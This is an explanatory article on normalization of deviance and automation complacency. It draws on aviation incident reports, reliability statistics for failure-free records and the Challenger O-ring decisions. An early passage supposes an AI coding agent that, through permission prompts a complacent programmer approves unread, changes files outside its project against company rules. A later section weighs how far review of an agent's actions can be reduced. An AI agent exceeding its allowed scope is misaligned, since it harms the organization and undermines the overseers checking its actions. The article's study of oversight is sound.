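# Normalization of deviance and complacency in people who oversee reliable automation

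## What normalization of deviance and automation complacency mean

Normalization of deviance and automation complacency are two ways that supervision of a dangerous system weakens while the system seems to be working well. The first term comes from the sociology of organizations and the second from research on pilots. Both concern an overseer, a person or organization whose job is to watch a system for failures and step in. Both start from a good track record. A track record is the observed history of a system's operation, which people may count in flights, hours, sessions or actions.

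The pilot of a G-V business jet reported a minor incident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA's confidential service for incident reports from people who work in US aviation. He was cleared to cross a point on the arrival route at 14,000 feet. He set that altitude, left the autopilot to fly the descent and turned to the arrival information on another display while the other pilot was in the lavatory. The autopilot did not level off. When he looked back, the altimeter showed 13,300 feet, so he disconnected the autopilot and returned to 14,000. No controller challenged him, and the collision-avoidance system showed no conflict. In his account, reprinted in ASRS's *No Place for Complacency* (2017), he blames his own experience, because "for so many years of operating this equipment" the automation had never failed to do what he had set it to do.

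The descent through 14,000 feet was an anomaly, meaning behaviour outside what the design or the rules allow, whether or not harm follows. It was also a near miss, an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a defence held. In this case, it was luck that no other aircraft was close below.

The pilot's lapse is an example of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its actual risk calls for, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. His attention had slackened, but his standard had not changed. He knew what altitude he had to hold, and he corrected the error as soon as he saw it.

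Normalization of deviance, by contrast, is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's name for the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. Suppose the jet's operator had logged a dozen such overshoots, noted that none had led to a collision, and begun to treat 700 feet as an ordinary tolerance. Everyone involved might have watched the altimeter closely, measured the overshoot, and still accepted it. A remedy for complacency can therefore do nothing for normalization, because an organization that has shifted its standard will still accept the deviation when it monitors more closely.

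Automation complacency and normalization of deviance can reinforce each other. For example, a company's programmers might use an AI agent that writes and runs code. Before it acts, the agent shows a permission prompt, a request that its user approve the action. After hundreds of harmless prompts, a programmer becomes complacent and starts approving them without reading to the end. A few of these prompts ask to change files outside the agent's project, which the company's rules forbid. Months later, someone finds these changes in the logs. Because the changes have done no damage, the team normalizes the deviance by deciding that they are acceptable and relaxing the rule. The programmer then has even less reason to read the prompts.

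### Where the two ideas come from

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Vaughan, then at Boston College, had already written on corporate crime and expected to find another case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the presidential commission's report suggested "amoral, calculating managers" who had acted recklessly. She changed her mind about halfway through a year of studying the hearing transcripts. She told an interviewer for Davies (1996), *Risk in the rules*, that the actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* made the term "normalization of deviance" famous with its account of how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the rubber seals of the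 booster rockets.

Later summaries of the book differ over what drives the process. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017), the deviance became normal because nothing bad had happened when the problem was left alone. Columbia Magazine emphasizes production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice for readers in health care, describes a culture that minimized, explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. This sounds more like negligence than the conduct Vaughan described to Davies, in which engineers saw it as their job to understand and correct the anomalies. The difference matters for any argument about track records, because if schedule pressure was the main cause, the clean record only served to justify decisions made for other reasons.

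Vaughan did not limit the idea to large agencies. She told Davies that it "applies across the board", even to families, because behaviour can change in small steps that nobody in the group notices as a change. The idea is associated with organizations because the process affects standards that people share. A pilot working alone can also lower a private standard, but no meeting, memo or waiver will record the change.

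The word "complacency" came into research from pilots. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, and Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. In a sample, 62 percent came from pilots and other aircrew and 34 percent from air traffic controllers. Billings and colleagues marked automation as one of the first subjects for further study. They suspected that its effects on warnings and on coordination between people could cause serious problems that nobody yet fully understood.

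The same team wrote the system's coding manual, which describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ..." (quoted in Prinzel, 2002, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*). Researchers still repeat this definition. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the field, opens with it 43 years later. The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a behaviour (non-vigilance) and a judgement (that the assumption was unjustified). The judgement is hard to make because it requires knowing how much confidence the system's record justified.

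In a 1981 seminar paper on whether the term was useful for air safety, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener defined complacency more briefly, as "a low index of suspicion". In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, a review of the concept by the consultancy Aerossurance, he observed that experience, training and knowledge should prevent accidents but also breed complacency. Wiener wanted researchers to study complacency properly before anyone designed countermeasures, and the first laboratory experiments had begun by the end of the decade.

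### Automation bias, rule-breaking and fatigue

Automation bias is following an automated system's advice or output in place of one's own judgment, including when the system is wrong. It requires an output to follow, unlike complacency, which can occur with any system that nobody is watching closely. In an experiment by Victor Riley, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. Gawron discusses this under the separate heading of over-reliance, but it is close to automation bias.

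Complacency is hard to distinguish from automation bias when the automation's output is the absence of an alarm. On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people and leaving one survivor. Investigators blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have made them confirm that the flaps and slats on the wings were extended. They cited the take-off warning system as a contributing factor because it never alerted the crew. Prinzel classes the accident as complacency. But if the pilots took the absence of an alarm to mean the plane was ready for take-off, they were following an output, and skipping the checklist would be a result of automation bias.

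People who deliberately break a rule know the rule and know that they are departing from it. In normalization of deviance, people gradually stop seeing the act as a departure. A near miss on a railway close to Bessacarr, near Doncaster in England, on May 14, 2015, is hard to classify as one or the other. A team of track workers walked back from their site after lunch without having the line blocked to trains. According to Aerossurance's account of the official investigation, the workers explained that they had walked back the same way earlier, also with trains running, and assumed the second walk would be no different because nothing had happened on the first. Their choice to go without protection looks like a violation, but all of them called it complacency, and they had come to treat the walk as normal after doing it once without harm. The classification depends on whether they still thought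 of the second walk as an exception.

Incident reports are a poor guide to how common deliberate violations are, because people who break a rule on purpose have less reason to report it, even to a confidential service. Billings and colleagues found very few deliberate violations and many inadvertent ones in the first quarter's reports.

Fatigue also makes people miss things, and from the outside it can look like complacency. A mechanic in the NASA ASRS collection changed the fan blade pins on a regional jet's engine and left a ratchet inside. The engine was extensively damaged when the crew ran it up to full power. The published extract of a second mechanic's report reads, "The procedure was not followed." The first mechanic had often done the job before, and noted that it was very early in the morning on the first day back after three days off, and that "overconfidence or complacency may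 have figured in". The days off make accumulated tiredness less likely, but the early hour could still have contributed to fatigue. In principle the two causes can be separated, because fatigue should also impair unfamiliar work and should lift with sleep, while complacency affects familiar work and can occur in someone fully rested, but a single incident doesn't allow that comparison. The case also involves no automation, and counts as complacency only in aviation's wider sense of overconfidence from repetition.

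### The claim and what would count against it

These cases suggest that trust based on a track record tends to exceed what the record supports. Trust here means visible conduct, namely how often an overseer checks and which anomalies an organization lets pass. Research that Prinzel summarizes offers a plausible mechanism. People's trust in a machine drops after a malfunction, then recovers and keeps growing as long as the machine doesn't malfunction again. Long stretches without failure may therefore encourage poor monitoring.

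Growing trust is not a fault in itself. A pilot who still watched the altimeter as anxiously after ten years as in the first week would have less attention left for fuel, weather and other traffic. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance reviews, says operators weigh the lighter workload from less monitoring against the risk of a failure. She recommends that investigators describe how people perceive and tolerate risk instead of using the label "complacency". On that view some relaxation is sensible, and trust is a fault only when it gets ahead of what is justified.

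Critics doubt that anyone can prove an operator was complacent. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, presents their argument that proof requires showing an observer sampled an instrument less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very difficult to define. A missed signal isn't proof, because even a well-judged pattern of checks will miss some. Without a known optimal rate, calling an error "complacency" only renames it. The NASA ASRS collection includes at least one case that supports the critics. A first officer on a Boeing 767, after decades of raising the landing gear correctly, moved the flap handle instead and had no idea why. That was a slip of the hand, which "complacency" doesn't explain. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, whom Aerossurance quotes, add that using the label blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

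The claim would be weaker if overseers reduced their checks about as far as the record warrants, so that a sensible division of attention would also have missed most of the failures they miss. It would also be weaker if people overlooked failures just as often in new or erratic systems as in long-proven ones, since a good record would then not explain their inattention. For organizations, the corresponding evidence would be that managers under pressure accept anomalies whether or not earlier ones turned out harmless. Distraction is a rival explanation that already has some support. Gawron cites an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the major problem and distraction by another task was its most frequent cause. The G-V pilot was also distracted, although by his own account he allowed the distraction because he trusted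 the autopilot.

The way these cases are reported also favours the claim. Pilots write to the ASRS and governments appoint commissions when something has gone wrong, while overseers who were right to relax file no report. A pilot who explains a lapse afterwards also already knows how it ended. A fair test therefore has to start with the record as it stood before the failure and estimate how much risk was still possible given that record.

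## How much a failure-free record proves

A system that has never failed can still have a failure rate well above zero. Its record only limits how high that rate is likely to be, and the limit depends on the number of trials, meaning the occasions on which the system could have failed, such as flights.

### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and that no trial affects another. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The chance shrinks as p grows, so a long clean run counts against high values of p. A common convention is to find the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

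p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of about 3 percent, and a thousand give about 0.3 percent.

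The bound measures how hard the test was: a system with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying below the bound. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the trials began. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on either.

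The simplest Bayesian counterpart to the rule of three is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which puts the probability of failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials. Its prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, use the same formula to consider how far to trust a software development method that has succeeded every time so far. For a system that has never run, the rule gives a failure probability of one half, which is far too pessimistic for most carefully designed systems. After a thousand clean trials it gives about 0.1 percent, a third of the rule-of-three figure, because Laplace's rule averages over the possible rates while the rule of three gives an upper limit.

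Space shuttles had flown 24 missions without a loss before Challenger's last launch. From that record alone, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of losing a flight is 11.7 percent, or more than one in nine, and Laplace's rule estimates the chance at one in 26. Both figures ignore everything engineers knew about the design, so neither is a good estimate of the shuttle's risk, but they show how little 24 safe flights could rule out.

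The 24 safe flights barely helped to choose between the two estimates of the loss rate that the physicist Richard Feynman contrasted after the accident, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A run that long was nearly certain at the lower rate and still had a 78.6 percent chance at the higher one. The record therefore favoured the lower rate by a factor of only 1.27, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should have become 56 percent confident in the lower one. A factor of 20 would have taken about 300 safe flights. NASA would have needed about 3,000 to show by flying alone that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

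The standard for road traffic is much stricter. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation for self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND. To have 95 percent confidence in a rate of about one death per 100 million miles, a developer would need 275 million miles of test driving without a death, which agrees with the rule of three. Driving continuously at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

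A small upper bound on the failure probability can also allow many failures when people use a system heavily. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models. If an AI agent has completed 1,000 actions without failure and its failure probability is at the upper bound of 0.3%, it would be expected to fail 3,000 times in its next million actions.

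### What the bound assumes

Both rules assume that the trials are independent, that the probability of failure stays constant, and that every failure is detected. Real records seldom meet all three conditions.

Failures often come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. Inputs that cause failures tend to arrive together, one error can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely, and operating conditions can get steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather. Clustering reduces the effective number of trials. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions across 20 tasks without a failure, and whatever makes it go wrong affects a whole task at once. The record then contains only 20 trials, so the upper bound on the share of bad tasks is 14 percent. Counting each action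 as a trial would have suggested a bound of 0.3 percent.

Assuming independence can make a system look better than it is, but Salako and Zhao find situations in which the assumption still supports cautious claims. They also find others in which a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures would. A system that fails in long spells may also work in long spells, so an unbroken run of successes is quite consistent with such a system. A few scattered failures would be evidence against that pattern. They warn assessors not to begin testing with too little confidence in a system, because in their model good results would eventually reduce that confidence further.

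Changes to the system weaken the record too. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. They think confidence in a fix can come only from running the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused. On a strict reading, a company that updates its software every month never has more than a month of evidence about the version in use, however long the product has been on sale.

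The old record may keep part of its value when the conditions of use change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. Their hypothetical assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 percent sure that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. Given those beliefs, the method calculates the lowest confidence the assessor could consistently have that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

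On these figures, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 failure-free summer ones. Added to 200 summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 percent, and by then each further winter scenario adds less. The ratio depends on the assumed beliefs, and the example is favourable because the assessor expects the new conditions to be easier. Someone taking a car from summer into winter could not use the earlier evidence on the same grounds.

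The remaining assumption is that people recognize failures when they happen. Even a complete list of failures can mislead if it omits their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor may draw dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious with the data.

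The outcomes are hard to judge. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are sound, so their warning applies even to a log that omits no failures.

### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Aviation engineers ran into these limits early because their targets were so strict. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this was not unreasonable, since it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

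Even in a Bayesian analysis, a failure-free test is weak evidence of reliability far beyond the test's own length. Littlewood and Strigini show that after a period without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give even odds to another failure-free period of the same length. To conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours, such an observer must therefore watch for a billion hours without seeing a failure. A strong prior can shorten the wait, but the conclusion then rests mostly on the prior. Someone who needs a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must in effect have believed in the million-hour figure before testing began.

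Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait was about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Even then, a single failure would have been too little evidence for a firm judgement.

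One shortcut for estimating reliability is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improving failure rate. For one experimental program, this projection required programmers to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

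The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority vote can override one that goes wrong. If the versions fail independently, the calculated reliability is high. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

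Some practitioners concluded from these arguments that probabilities were a dangerous distraction in software assurance, while others used the impossibility of a demonstration to defend certifying software without one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected both conclusions. They argued that the public benefits from knowing when the evidence supports only limited confidence. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, such as the 1 in 10,000 that some readers had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

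Cheaper computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but the simulation may not be faithful, and the program that checks the results may not be correct. Some targets have also become stricter. The protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B power station twenty years earlier.

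The more constructive replies bring in evidence from outside the record. Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, separates the chance that a system has no relevant faults at all from its failure rate if it does have some. Write q for the chance that it is fault-free and f for the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand. The chance of surviving n demands is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n

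With q at 0.9, this chance never falls below 90 percent, however large n is. No amount of failure-free operation could establish that q alone, so the evidence for it has to come from design, analysis and verification. Rushby adds that among ten aircraft types with the same q, one would probably have faults, and earlier failure-free operation still matters for that one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise argue that what developers know before road testing can bring substantial advantages if the design justifies strong expectations of safety.

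A developer can also release a system in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose keeping early use small enough to contain the risk and expanding it as safe operation accumulates. The size of each step matters because, by the rule of three, n clean trials leave room for up to about 3m/n expected failures in the next m. Running ten times as many trials as the existing record could bring 30 failures, while running a tenth as many could bring 0.3. The early stages need some other protection because there is hardly any record yet. Strigini (2025) suggests a backup argument that still limits the probability of an accident if the main safety claim proves wrong. It reduces the initial risk but stops helping after a while.

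### When fewer checks are justified

An overseer need not check everything forever, even though there are strict limits on what a failure-free record can prove. Checking takes time and money, and at some point the risk may be too small to justify it. The optimal amount of checking is often hard to define, but a simple rule gives a rough answer if someone can estimate four quantities.

Let p be the probability that an action is a failure, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of one check. The detection rate, d, is the share of actual failures or dangerous actions that the overseer notices. If noticing a failure prevents the whole loss, a check saves p·d·L on average, and it pays for itself when

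p·d·L > c

Suppose a programmer reviews each action of an AI agent before it runs. A review costs $0.50, about half a minute of work at $60 an hour, and a harmful action costs $10,000. Suppose also, for now, that every harmful action eventually comes to light, whether or not the review catches it. If reviews catch 80% of harmful actions, reviewing pays as long as more than 1 action in 16,000 is harmful. The 3/n bound falls to that level after 48,000 harmless actions, and it is reasonable to stop reviewing then. This is cautious, because the rule is strictly based on the average risk, and the bound is higher. Using Laplace's estimate, the programmer could stop after about 16,000.

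The size of the loss matters as much as the record. If a harmful action costs $1 million, the same programmer needs 4.8 million clean actions before stopping the checks. An overseer of a system that can kill people will rarely have a record long enough to justify giving up checks by itself.

If the programmer skims and notices only one harmful action in ten, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 2,000, and the bound reaches it after only 6,000 clean actions. The agent is no safer than before, but checking looks worthless because the programmer does it poorly. A complacent overseer who applies the rule correctly will therefore find a reason to stop checking.

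The difference is easiest to see at 12,000 clean actions, when the bound is 1 in 4,000. At that rate, an unchecked action carries an expected loss of $2.50. A careful review would cost $0.50 and save $2.00, while a skim would cost $0.50 and save $0.25. The programmer is right that skimming isn't worth the time, but wrong to infer that the agent no longer needs supervision. A careful review would still be worth its cost, and restricting what the agent can do might be too.

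The calculation changes again if failures come to light only when a check catches them. A crash is obvious, but a leaked password or an altered file outside the agent's project may go unnoticed. If p is the true failure rate and checks catch a fraction d of failures, failures appear in the record at the rate p·d. The rule of three limits only that product, so after n actions with no recorded failure, the upper bound on p is 3/(n·d). For 1,000 such actions and a detection rate of 0.1, the bound is about 3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if every failure were detected.

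Putting this corrected bound into the cost rule removes the apparent reward for poor checking. A check can now save at most 3L/n, because the detection rate cancels out. With the same costs, the record justifies stopping after 60,000 clean actions, whether the overseer notices eight failures in ten or one in ten. At that point, the programmer who skims could defensibly stop skimming but would not be justified in trusting the agent, because the record shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, each action carries an expected loss of $5, ten times the price of a check.

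All this assumes that the overseer knows the detection rate. They can't learn it from a clean log, which looks the same whether there were no failures or the checks missed them all. The rate may also differ between kinds of failure. A reviewer who reliably spots deleted files may never recognize subtle security flaws, in which case a clean record is no evidence that those flaws are absent.

Checking only a sample lowers the detection rate further. An overseer who checks one action in five and notices 80 percent of the failures among those detects 16 percent of all failures, so 1,000 clean actions support an upper bound of about 1.9 percent on the failure rate. Each cut in checking therefore weakens the evidence from the next thousand clean actions, even as the growing total makes the system look safer.

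## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

Hot gas leaking through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket destroyed Challenger. Two rubber rings were supposed to seal that joint, and engineers had been finding damage to rings like these since the shuttle's second flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) gives the fullest account of how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, dealt with the damage, and includes many of the memos and much of the testimony.

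### The joint and what the design required

Thiokol made each booster's steel case in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. The rim of one segment, called the tang, fitted into a U-shaped slot in the rim of the next, called the clevis. Two O-rings, loops of synthetic rubber about a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap between tang and clevis. Putty filled the space between the O-rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup in case the primary failed to seal. Another pair of O-rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

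Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in these field joints, so any burning was a departure from the design. NASA also required such systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission successfully if one part failed. The secondary ring was supposed to meet that requirement.

NASA engineers doubted the joint before any shuttle flew. In 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, although the design analysis had predicted that they would close up. Thiokol's engineers did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1979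 he drafted a memo, signed by his branch chief, warning that the secondary O-ring could come completely away from the surface it was meant to seal. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo.

In November 1980 NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R. The 1 meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant that it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the backup, a secondary O-ring, would seal once the motor had reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. After further tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement. NASA headquarters signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst combinations of dimensions.

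The case for keeping the joint rested partly on the record of the Titan III, a rocket with a similar joint that used a single O-ring. More than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. But in the Titan, insulation on neighbouring segments pressed together and often kept the gas from reaching the O-ring. Thiokol's O-rings had only putty in front of them and had to take the main force of the pressure. George Morefield, an engineer with Titan experience, told Marshall in 1984 that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

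### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. No primary field-joint ring recovered from a later flight had deeper erosion. By the design standard, the joint had not worked as intended. But nobody raised the erosion at the next mission's flight readiness review, the series of meetings in which contractors, project managers and finally headquarters certify that a shuttle is fit to launch. Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system either.

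The first full review of O-ring erosion followed mission 41-B in February 1984, when one field joint and one nozzle joint came back damaged. By then Thiokol had a new standard for judging the damage. It had calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). This left a margin of 0.005 inches, or about 5.5 percent. Marshall recorded that no remedy was necessary, and headquarters approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur.

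In April 1984, after the decision, NASA deputy administrator Hans Mark ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan the next month but did not deliver its final response until August 1985. The shuttle kept flying in the meantime, and two more missions in 1984 returned with heat damage or erosion in a field joint.

One of the safety checks contributed to the damage. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks. The air could blow holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas into jets. When the test pressure at the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 psi, the share of flights with nozzle O-ring damage went from 12 to 56 percent. At 200 psi it reached 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. The connection also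 gave them a familiar explanation for erosion, which may have made the erosion look better understood than it was.

### The cold launch and the launch constraint

Mission 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas had passed the primary ring in two field joints, which engineers called "blow-by", and for the first time a secondary ring showed heat effects. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, saw that the grease between the rings had turned as black as coal. Blow-by worried him more than the earlier erosion, in which a jet of gas could cut into a ring that had already sealed the joint. In blow-by, gas was getting past a ring that had not sealed yet and wearing it away much faster.

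Thiokol compared the damage with its predicted limits and with earlier flights. In February it told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It still concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its argument relied partly on the secondary ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting as a backup two years earlier. Marshall's shuttle projects office received an 18-page briefing, which Marshall reduced to one chart for headquarters. In that chart, Marshall left out temperature and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", citing the 1984 review that had accepted erosion.

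Thiokol then tested how fast a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

Mission 51-B, which flew in warm weather in April 1985, had worse damage. When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint in June, it found that the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. He and Thiokol concluded that the leak check, done at 100 psi, had missed a defective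 ring, and they raised the pressure to 200 psi.

In July, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules barred launches until someone resolved the problem or gave sufficient reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the six missions before Challenger, and five of them came back with heat damage, erosion or blow-by. He told the Commission that addressing a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". The managers above Marshall did not know the constraint existed.

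Marshall put no similar constraint on the field joints, which already had the 200 psi check. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle, Marshall should have doubted the same kind of analysis for the field joint. Boisjoly had made that connection on July 31, 1985, when he warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life".

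Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history of O-ring damage to headquarters on August 19. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but said it was safe to fly if the joints passed the leak check and met certain other conditions. Thiokol set up a task force to find a better seal. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the task force's delays.

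By December Thiokol was asking Marshall to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although it had not solved them. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who made the request, told the Commission he did so "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, someone marked the problem closed. Mulloy later said that this was a mistake, and that the constraint had still been in force but had been waived.

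### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers in Utah discussed the cold by telephone with Marshall's staff in Alabama and managers at the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be harder and slower to seal, so the primary ring might fail too late for the secondary ring to seal the joint. Lund recommended waiting until the O-rings reached at least 53°F.

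That limit also came from the flight record. Thiokol chose 53°F because it was the lowest temperature a shuttle had flown at, although that flight had produced the worst blow-by in a field joint. Boisjoly had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal conditions, which he defined as "within the data base we had". By then even the engineers who opposed the launch had stopped insisting on the original standard of no erosion, so they were defending the limits of past experience instead.

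Mulloy testified to the Rogers Commission that he had objected to creating a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

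Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Because a test ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed, the managers concluded that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal. They also counted on the secondary ring. Thiokol then recommended the launch. Lund said afterwards that he had felt obliged to prove that the motor would not work, when his usual duty was to show that it was ready.

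Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing. He believed the company had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought that interpretation was absurd, since so large a mass of propellant would hardly cool even in extreme cold. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and did not tell the shuttle program manager or the headquarters official in charge about it. When Challenger launched the next morning, the O-rings were at an estimated 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous minimum.

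### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan finds a five-step cycle in the years before the accident. A signal of potential danger appears, officials acknowledge that the risk has increased, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle launches. In 1984, for example, the signal was the damage on 41-B. Thiokol acknowledged the increased risk in a problem report, engineers compared 0.090 inches with 0.095, headquarters accepted the result, and the next mission flew.

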